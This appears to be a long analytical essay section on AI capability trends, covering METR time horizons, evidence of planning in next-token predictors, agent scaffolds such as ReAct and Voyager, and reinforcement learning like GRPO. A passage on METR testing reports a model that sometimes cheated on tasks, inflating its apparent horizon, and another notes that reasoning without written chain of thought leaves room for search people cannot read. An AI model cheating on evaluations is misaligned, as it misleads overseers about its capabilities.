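P is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitted parameters are α, which reflects how capable the agent is, and β, which reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which P is 50%. The left side is then 0, so log₂ t equals α/β. If α is 6 and β is 0.75, with t in minutes, the horizon is 2⁸, or 256 minutes. The same agent would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 71 minutes.

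METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems also wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. METR is interested in work such as fixing a complicated program, where every repair exposes another problem and one has to remember what has already failed.

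The table shows some of METR's estimates. The first three come from an older set of tasks, and the next five come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last is METR's November 2026 estimate, taken from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information, a technology news site.

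| Model | Release | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
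| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | |

Developers changed both their training methods and the size of their models over these years, so the table can't show the effect of size alone.

### How fewer mistakes lead to longer tasks

Horizons can grow this much without any new ability. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one failed step ruins the task. The agent then completes n steps with probability pⁿ, which falls to 50% when

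n = ln 0.5 / ln p

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent manage tasks about ten times as long, and halving the error rate every seven months would double that length every seven months.

METR's results suggest that it is too simple to model every task as a series of equally risky steps. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. At the time, METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so under this model GPT-5 would have succeeded on each task roughly half the time. Six runs of the same task would then all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. GPT-5 actually succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks and failed every time on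 another third.

So some tasks seem to contain an obstacle that GPT-5 can't get past on any attempt, while others contain nothing it gets wrong. Bad luck at some step isn't the main reason for failure.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is further evidence against independence. If steps were independent, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, however reliable the agent was. METR's figures for GPT-3.5 were 36 and 10 seconds, which is close to that ratio. For Claude Opus 4.6, its initial estimates in February 2026 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of almost 14. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered the 50% horizon to about 12 hours, but the ratio would still be far too high for independent steps.

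A smooth rise in the average could consist of many small jumps, as models go from always failing to always succeeding on one task after another. METR's graph therefore can't rule out that a particular skill arrived suddenly. It can only show whether any such skill was general enough to improve results across the whole set of tasks at once.

The simple model also leaves out recovery from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Suppose an agent gets one step in a hundred wrong but notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors. Only one step in a thousand then ruins the task, and the 50% point moves from 69 steps to 693, even though the agent makes mistakes at the same rate.

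Recovering from failure is part of pursuing a goal, so if Kwa and colleagues are right about the cause, agents have gradually become better at pursuing goals over several years and many models.

### Has the growth become faster?

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. With its newer task set, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, horizons would become about 3.6, 7 and 17 times as long each year.

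The apparent acceleration depends partly on the choice of tasks. With the older set, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 (confidence interval 129 to 211 days), so the long-run rate of 196 days was still plausible. With the newer set, the interval was 107 to 161 days, which excludes that rate. The newer tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

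The scale can also exaggerate progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A small gain in ability could therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase but takes a much larger gain in ability. They don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

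Models passed through that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it may account for some of the speed-up since 2024. It can't account for the growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, an increase of about 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Both horizon estimates are uncertain, but this pace is well above the long-run rate.

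A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about ten times a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it took up a large share of their computing. This slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November, when the doubling time was still about 3.6 months, according to Faisal's article. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also estimated that month that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as before October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times.

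Readers of the forum post raised a better objection. They pointed out that recent models look much closer to the earlier trend at 80% reliability than at 50%. One reader added that some METR staff suspected measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. The 80% figure may be more relevant to self-improvement, since an agent that ruins its own code half the time will not improve much unless something catches the failures.

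The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

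Together, these results support exponential growth that became faster around 2023 or 2024. They are much weaker evidence that the growth rate is still rising.

### Is there a jump anywhere in the record?

In early 2025 there were reasonable arguments for expecting a jump, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought agents might reach an eight-hour horizon by August of that year. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps, and GPT-5's horizon was under four hours on either set of tasks.

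A jump since then would be harder to see, because METR has been running out of difficult tasks. Its January 2026 set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. It considers measurements above 16 hours on this set unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, but she also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

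Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists three results: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of them a robust measurement. Someone who saw only the largest number would conclude there had been an enormous jump.

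METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The most convincing candidate for a jump comes from a different test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what GPT-6 Astra can do without the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that models normally write out before they answer. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that these time horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. It did much better than earlier models on puzzles and other tasks that require several steps of reasoning in sequence.

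The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly everything in the test. The plausible range is 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes using only maths problems. This looks like a real break from the trend. The ability matters for the claim because a network that can reason further without writing anything down has more room for a search that people can't read. We can't tell from the scores whether size, training or a design change was responsible.

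METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI agents as significantly weaker at strategic judgement than at software projects where progress is easy to check. The agents finished projects of that kind that would take experts days or weeks, such as recreating a complex program without seeing its code. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

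Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the exponential trend is misleading about everyday work. He compared an estimate of the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September, derived from a broader index of AI performance, with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The estimate was 26.7 hours, while the companies' own figures were about 12 and 9 minutes, or 133 and 177 times smaller. OpenAI's figure had also grown far more slowly since June than the extrapolations predicted.

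Some of this gap may come from requests that no agent could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would make its horizon look very short. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when they are scored on the overall quality of the result as well as on what a program can check.

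Of these tasks, designing a useful test comes closest to choosing a goal, because it requires deciding what is worth measuring. Even so, METR assigned the task. The abilities that have grown exponentially are mostly ones where someone other than the model had already defined success.

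## Do models plan ahead when they are trained only to predict?

Companies train the agents in METR's tests to finish tasks, so those agents' long time horizons can't show how much planning a model learns from prediction alone. Although the training loss scores one token at a time, the right prediction sometimes depends on a word that comes later. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word is "an" if the writer is about to say "accountant" and "a" if the word is "bookkeeper". A model that reliably predicts the right article may be anticipating the noun.

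### How later words shape earlier computation

A GPT model does some computation at every token of a text, and at later tokens it can use the stored results through a mechanism called attention. The loss on the twentieth token, which measures how poorly the model predicted it, therefore depends partly on what the model computed at the fifth. Training calculates the gradient, which is how a small change to each weight would alter the total loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This improves the computation at the fifth token to help predict the twentieth.

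Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as a sum:

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

Here ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction at position j, and θᵢ denotes the weights as used at position i. The weights are the same everywhere, but the sum separates their effects by position. Terms with j = i improve the immediate prediction, while terms with j > i train the model to compute information at position i that helps with later predictions.

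The text is fixed during training, so none of these terms rewards the model for changing it. A model can learn to prepare for the word "accountant", but it can't learn to write "accountant" in order to make the rest of the page easier to predict.

A model may also compute information that helps with later predictions by accident. Wu and colleagues call it pre-caching when a model computes something that is useless for the current prediction but will help with a later one. They call results breadcrumbs if they serve the current prediction and happen to help later as well. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models. They removed every gradient term with j greater than i, so that the prediction error at a later position j could not affect what the model learned to compute at position i.

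The first test used strings of random numbers. At 99% of positions the model only had to repeat the current number, but at the other 1% it had to calculate a sine from each of the previous ten numbers and add them up. Computing each sine as its number arrives makes this much easier, even though about 90% of the sines never get used. The ordinary model computed them early and reached a loss of 0.096. The myopic model's loss was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

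On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability. A model that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, which means that most of the benefit of context came from breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues then trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and found that pre-caching mattered more as the models grew.

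Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a wider gap in tiny models trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. The myopic models learned parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the normally trained models, so the extra loss must come from something other than simple syntax.

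Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2, a Google model. The internal features that best predicted words up to five tokens ahead tended to serve the immediate next token. This fits the breadcrumbs explanation and is a reason for caution when researchers read a future word from a model's internal activity, as they often can. Doing so doesn't show that the model is using the word as a plan, since it would also work on a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

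### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

To show that a model plans, researchers have to change the supposed plan and see whether the text changes with it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model continued a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

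The researchers set out to show that the model did not plan, expecting it to pick a rhyme only at the end of the line. Instead, they found that it represented "rabbit" internally before it began the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

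Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so this is only indirect evidence about pure predictors. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version of the experiment in *What's the plan?* on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, some base and some tuned. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", they averaged the model's internal activity at the end of lines with each rhyme, subtracted the "-ick" average from the "-ain" average, and added the result, slightly enlarged, at a single token.

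In one case, a tuned model had continued a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". After the change, it favoured "sun and rain" over "every trick", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. Maar and colleagues also tested whether the models' unaltered lines led up to their rhymes. They removed the first line of each poem and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model, including the base models, restored the original rhyme more often than chance.

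The same pattern appeared in answers to questions. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it more likely to write "a" and less likely to write "an" before it reached the noun. The effects were generally stronger in larger models and after tuning, but base models, which are trained only to predict, already showed them.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. The model's representation of a future word must cause it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences like the one about the accountant. The tuned model with 14 billion weights chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the internal features for "accountant" made the larger model less likely to write "an", and strengthening them in cases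 it had got wrong made "an" much more likely.

The base models did slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an", but worse on a task that involved counting. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the base models tended to choose "are" instead of "is". They could work out that the answer was 1, but often didn't use it early enough to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in rhyming poems than Anthropic had. Near the end of the second line, the Qwen models typically retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Changing the rhyme changed the words before it, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme any more likely than the old words had. Larger models sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", before writing its last word, but planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

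In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared 14 models from three families. In many of them, the coming rhyme could be read from the model's activity at the line break, more clearly in the larger models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with another rhyme. This redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the time. It never worked in the 4-billion and 12-billion Gemma models. The difference between the Gemma models looks like one of the sudden changes that believers in emergence expect, but size alone can't explain it, because the swap also failed in a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

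The other models relied on the rhyme word itself throughout the second line. This doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues, who could steer every model at that word. A model could rely on the rhyme word and still plan, just as a poet can plan a line while glancing back at the previous one. Ma and Rui's experiment mainly shows where a model keeps the information it needs.

This planning is real but short-range, and it is less general than it would have to be to support the claim about GPT. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and for rhymes, and concluded that models learn planning piece by piece, wherever it lowers the loss enough. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the parts of a model that carried a rhyme forward contributed little when it answered questions. These experiments show no general planner forming inside a base model, though much larger predictors may plan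 further ahead.

### A simple puzzle that prediction fails to teach

The best evidence against models learning to plan by prediction comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They built a star-shaped puzzle, with several arms leading out from a central point. The model gets the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out the path.

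Suppose the start is 7 and the goal is 22, and the star has these three arms:

- 7 → 12 → 31 → 90
- 7 → 45 → 8 → 22
- 7 → 3 → 60 → 51

The answer is 7, 45, 8, 22. The only hard part is choosing 45 over 12 and 3. One easy way is to work backwards from 22, since only 8 leads to 22 and only 45 leads to 8.

During training, however, the model sees the correct answer up to the token it is predicting. It has just seen 45, so to predict 8 it can find the connection that starts with 45 and copy the other end. It can then predict 22 from 8 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

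Once the model has learned to copy, it can learn to look ahead only from the first choice. That choice depends on a chain of steps, and getting most of them right doesn't improve the model's prediction. If the model had ten possible operations to try at each of five steps, only one combination in 100,000 might work.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 of these puzzles until they fitted the training examples perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as they would have by picking an arm at random, which is about 20% of the time with five arms. When the researchers started a model down a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there.

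The failure occurred in transformers, the type of network behind GPT, and in Mamba, a different type of network. It also occurred in GPT-2 large, which had already been trained on ordinary text from the internet. Any ability to look ahead that GPT-2 had learned from that text did not carry over to this simple puzzle.

The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a perfect next-token predictor would solve every star. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this but argue that training may never produce such a predictor. In the example, there is a network that always gives 45 the right probability, but training doesn't find it.

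One attempted repair replaced the visible part of the answer with blank tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy and had to work out the whole path from the puzzle. Models trained this way solved some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases they couldn't even fit the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes the method as inconsistent. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that a related change, training models to predict several tokens at once, made them only modestly less short-sighted.

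The other fix was to have the model write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. Each step then has only one possible answer, and even models trained from scratch learned the task much better. This worked with ordinary next-token prediction, so the objective fails only when the text puts a decision before the reasoning behind it. A model that writes out its reasoning first can avoid the problem if its training text shows the reasoning in a useful order.

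Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that novels might resemble the star. An author may invent a backstory that will resolve a conflict before writing the scene where the conflict appears. A model trained on the novel can predict the resolution from the conflict and the backstory, and may never learn that the author had to plan all three together. It would then write stories with arbitrary conflicts and forced endings. This is a conjecture, and they say it would be hard to test.

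Planning ahead is probably easier to learn from most text than from the star. The points in the star are numbered at random, so a model can't tell from the number 45 that it leads to 22, whereas the opening of a novel usually contains hints about its ending. Text also contains easy cases that can prepare a model for harder ones. Choosing "an" before "accountant" requires looking only one word ahead, and there are millions of examples. Even so, Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the same weakness helps to explain why planning appears so late. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, the text supplies the word anyway, so the model doesn't have to continue from its own mistake.

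### The claim that language models cannot plan

Some critics make the stronger claim that models of this kind can't plan at all. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that small errors must build up as a model writes. He multiplies success rates as in the simple model of long tasks, but for tokens instead of steps. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. If he is right, long pieces of work will almost always fail.

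GPT-6 Astra completes about half of the tasks that take a person a work week, even though these need far more than 200 tokens. Like the simple model, the calculation leaves out recovery from mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan also objected in 2024 that the calculation describes a model that knows a good plan but makes mistakes carrying it out. Software that checks each step and goes back could correct those mistakes, but it wouldn't help on the star puzzle, because the model never learned which arm to choose.

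Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning, points out that a language model uses the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the problem is. He and his co-authors argue that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own" (quoted in Maar and colleagues). They concluded that language models can't plan by themselves but can help when paired with other software that checks their plans.

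The argument is sound for a single token but much weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning, because such a model can use more tokens on a harder problem. Maar and colleagues add that people plan their sentences even though their ability to plan is also limited.

Kambhampati's argument implied that language models would fail at puzzles such as those in PlanBench, which asks a model to list the actions that turn one arrangement of objects into another. Some versions disguise the names of the actions so that familiar words don't give away the answer. Early language models did badly on planning tests, but in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench tasks without help. Another study's title states its conclusion: *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025).

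Kambhampati's practical advice has held up better than his prediction. On PlanBench, GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with a scaffold built around PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. With the scaffold, it solved every problem in three of the four tasks and more than 90% in the fourth, and GPT-5-mini improved from about 77% to 92%. Some models can clearly plan on their own, but outside help still made others much more reliable.

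These results refute the claim that language models can't plan, at least for current systems. They don't show that training on prediction alone is enough to produce planning, because all of these models also went through post-training.

### Planning a text and planning to change the world

A model that picks "rabbit" and then writes a line that leads to it is planning text, because both the goal and the steps towards it are words. Planning to change the world means choosing an action for its effect on something outside the text, such as a restaurant booking, and finding out whether it worked.

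The experiments on base models show only the first, and next-token training gives a model no practice in acting and then dealing with the result. PlanBench lies somewhere between the two. A model has to predict how each action would change a set of objects, but it can write the whole plan without moving anything or finding out that something has gone wrong.

*PlanBench-XL* (2026) comes closer to testing the second kind of planning. A model has to find the right tools in a very large collection and use them over many turns. Gemini-3.1-Pro succeeded 77% of the time, taking about 20 turns per task, while most of the other models stayed below 60%. Two small models with 8 billion weights scored zero. The 77% is lower than the 97% on PlanBench, as one would expect if acting is harder than writing a plan, but the models and tasks differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

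Planning a text could still be a useful starting point for planning in the world, because an agent acts by writing commands, searches and messages. A model that can plan the end of a sentence may be able to plan the end of a program in a similar way. When a scaffold runs that program, the plan affects things outside the text.

To support the claim that a text predictor could develop a general ability to set goals, researchers would have to show that a base model uses one representation of an outcome in the world across many domains. So far they have found representations of a rhyme, a noun and a number, and each guides a few nearby words.

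## What turned text predictors into agents?

Base models show only short-range planning, yet the agents of 2026 can finish long projects. Developers closed that gap in two ways. From 2022 they built software loops that let a model act and read the results, and soon afterwards they began using reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with checkable outcomes. If the loops alone had been enough, the original claim would look strong, because a predictor would already have had everything an agent needs except a way to act.

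### Loops around an unchanged model

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between thoughts and actions. The model writes a thought, such as what it still needs to find out, and then an action, such as a Wikipedia search. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The thoughts change nothing outside the text, but they help the model track and adjust its plan.

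The loop turns acting into a kind of text prediction, since the model only has to continue a record of someone solving a problem. Yao and colleagues put a few human-written examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a base model, without changing its weights. In a text game about household chores, the prompted model succeeded 34 percentage points more often than systems trained on thousands of tasks. So a model trained only to predict text could pursue a simple goal once people had built the loop and shown it what to do.

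It was less impressive at answering questions that required combining several Wikipedia pages, getting 27.4% right, compared with 29.4% when the same model reasoned without looking anything up. Yao and colleagues examined 50 of its failures and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including runs where the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced the gains in such games to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the tasks, rather than to reasoning. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could make performance worse. A model that copies the pattern of an example will seem persistent only on tasks that the example fits.

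In spring 2023, two popular programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, used similar loops but asked the user only for a goal. For a birthday dinner, such a program would work roughly like this:

1. The user states the goal, "Organise a birthday dinner for my mother."
2. The model lists subtasks, such as choosing a date and finding a restaurant.
3. The model picks an action for the first subtask, and the program carries it out.
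4. The program adds the result to the model's next prompt.
5. The model revises the list and picks another action, until it judges the goal complete.

These programs attracted a lot of attention but were not reliable enough for much real work. For *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a version of AutoGPT that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. It needed an average of 92 rounds of prompting to make a wooden tool. It never made a diamond one, and it failed all 12 attempts at unfamiliar tasks in a new world. Wang and colleagues point out that AutoGPT had no way to store a skill for later and no separate check on whether a subtask had succeeded. Without that check, if the model wrongly marked the restaurant as booked, it could go on to send the invitations.

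### Would a better scaffold have been enough?

In a 2023 debate on an online forum, one contributor thought that a program like AutoGPT might bring out a general intelligence that GPT-4 already partly had. People rely on linking one thought to the next, and running a model in a loop lets it do the same.

The sceptic replied that a future GPT would be dangerous with the simplest possible loop or not at all. On this view, a model's real thinking happens inside the network, and the text it writes for itself is a much weaker substitute. A generally intelligent model would work out how to use even a crude loop. If the first attempt failed, the fault would therefore lie in the model's weights, and a slightly better loop wouldn't fix it. The sceptic admitted that some absurdly simple addition to the prompt might prove this wrong.

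Voyager, Wang and colleagues' Minecraft system, is a good test of this argument because it used the same GPT-4 in a much better scaffold. GPT-4 wrote a program for each task, the game ran it, and the scaffold returned any errors for GPT-4 to fix. A separate call to GPT-4 then checked whether the task was complete. The scaffold saved working programs in a library for later programs to build on, which is a modest form of self-improvement.

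Voyager made a wooden tool in 6 rounds of prompting instead of 92 and found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other systems. The sceptic had therefore underestimated how much a good scaffold could get out of a model. But Voyager made a diamond tool in only one of three runs, and its results still depended heavily on the model. Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 to write the programs multiplied the number of items by 5.7.

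Voyager also proposed its own tasks. Minecraft sets no final goal, so GPT-4 chose what to do next from a description of the player's surroundings, possessions, and past successes and failures. When Wang and colleagues replaced these choices with random ones, Voyager discovered 93% fewer items. It also did worse with a list of tasks that people had designed. GPT-4 occasionally proposed something impossible, such as making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game.

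GPT-4 was choosing subgoals, not its ultimate goal, which Wang and colleagues had written into the prompt: "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". This instruction was vague enough to leave GPT-4 a lot of freedom, but it explains why Voyager kept looking for new items instead of building a house and staying in it.

### Training on answers that a program can check

The developers' second method was reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the scores of its own outputs. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the objective as the expected score, which one can write out as:

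J(θ) = Σ p(x) × π(y | x; θ) × r(x, y)

The sum runs over every question x and every possible answer y. The first factor is how often the question comes up, the second is the probability that a model with weights θ gives that answer, and r is the answer's score, typically 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Suppose a model faces two equally common questions and answers one correctly 90% of the time and the other 10%. Its expected score is 0.5, and training changes θ to raise that score.

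Unlike next-token prediction, this objective rewards a model for steering its text toward a right answer. Training makes an early sentence more likely if it tends to lead to one, even if the sentence adds nothing to the score directly.

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known model of this kind, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the model to use its chain of thought well. o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would have placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the country's mathematical olympiad. These results count against the forum sceptic's view of written reasoning, because they show that the text a model writes for itself can be very useful if the model has been trained to use it. But the sceptic was right that the weights had to change.

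In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek provided a better test of the original claim with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning. It used a short template to instruct the model to reason before answering, and simple rules to score whether the answer was right and whether the response followed the template.

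DeepSeek scored each answer relative to other answers to the same question, a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, and Aᵢ determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Aᵢ is 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one, so training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely.

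If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have received only 0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four had been wrong, each score would have equalled the mean, every Aᵢ would have been 0, and the model would have learned nothing from that question. This limits what the method can teach.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The model began to write much longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often.

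No rule required R1-Zero to check its work, so in that sense the habit emerged. Checking became more common over about 5.3 million scored attempts because it led to right answers. One sharp rise in accuracy came at the step where DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, which explains the rise.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and had limited ability in writing and general questions. Training on a narrow score would not correct these weaknesses. To make DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for wider use, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and further training on human preferences.

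### From single answers to whole tasks

A model solving a maths problem cannot act and see what happens. Researchers therefore extended the method to tasks that take many actions, and they call this agentic reinforcement learning. *SENTINEL* (2026) lists uses including web search, software engineering, online shopping and controlling phones and other devices. The model acts, reads the result and acts again, and its score often depends only on the final outcome.

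Recent work combines these two lines of research. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), for example, uses ReAct's loop of thoughts, actions and results as the format for training. In 2022 the model learned the loop from a few examples in its prompt, whereas training now adjusts the model's weights to make it better at working in that loop.

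*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the next action that a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose in the same situations before and after this training. One task was to write code over several turns, and the other was to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the lake situations, so its individual decisions were no better on average.

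The difference appeared after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, the trained model made the better choice 67.3% of the time in the coding tasks and 65.7% in the lake tasks. Starting from those errors, it completed 38.5% of the coding tasks, up from 22.9% before training, and 51.3% of the lake tasks, up from 38.6%.

This is the ability that ReAct's looping model lacked, and it is central to goal pursuit. It also fits the evidence that longer time horizons come partly from better recovery. However, when the trained model was allowed few turns, it had less chance to correct itself, so its advantage shrank and on some tasks disappeared or reversed. That would be a serious problem for an agent handling bank transfers, where a mistake may be impossible to undo.

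### Did training create the ability or draw it out?

Training clearly contributed a lot to the agents of 2026, but reinforcement learning can only reward something the model already does at least occasionally. The original claim is partly right if reinforcement learning mostly improves the reliability of abilities that came from predicting text, but it overstates the role of next-token prediction if reinforcement learning builds abilities the base model lacked.

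Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They usually make n attempts, count the c that are correct, and estimate it as:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts chosen at random are all wrong. With one correct attempt out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

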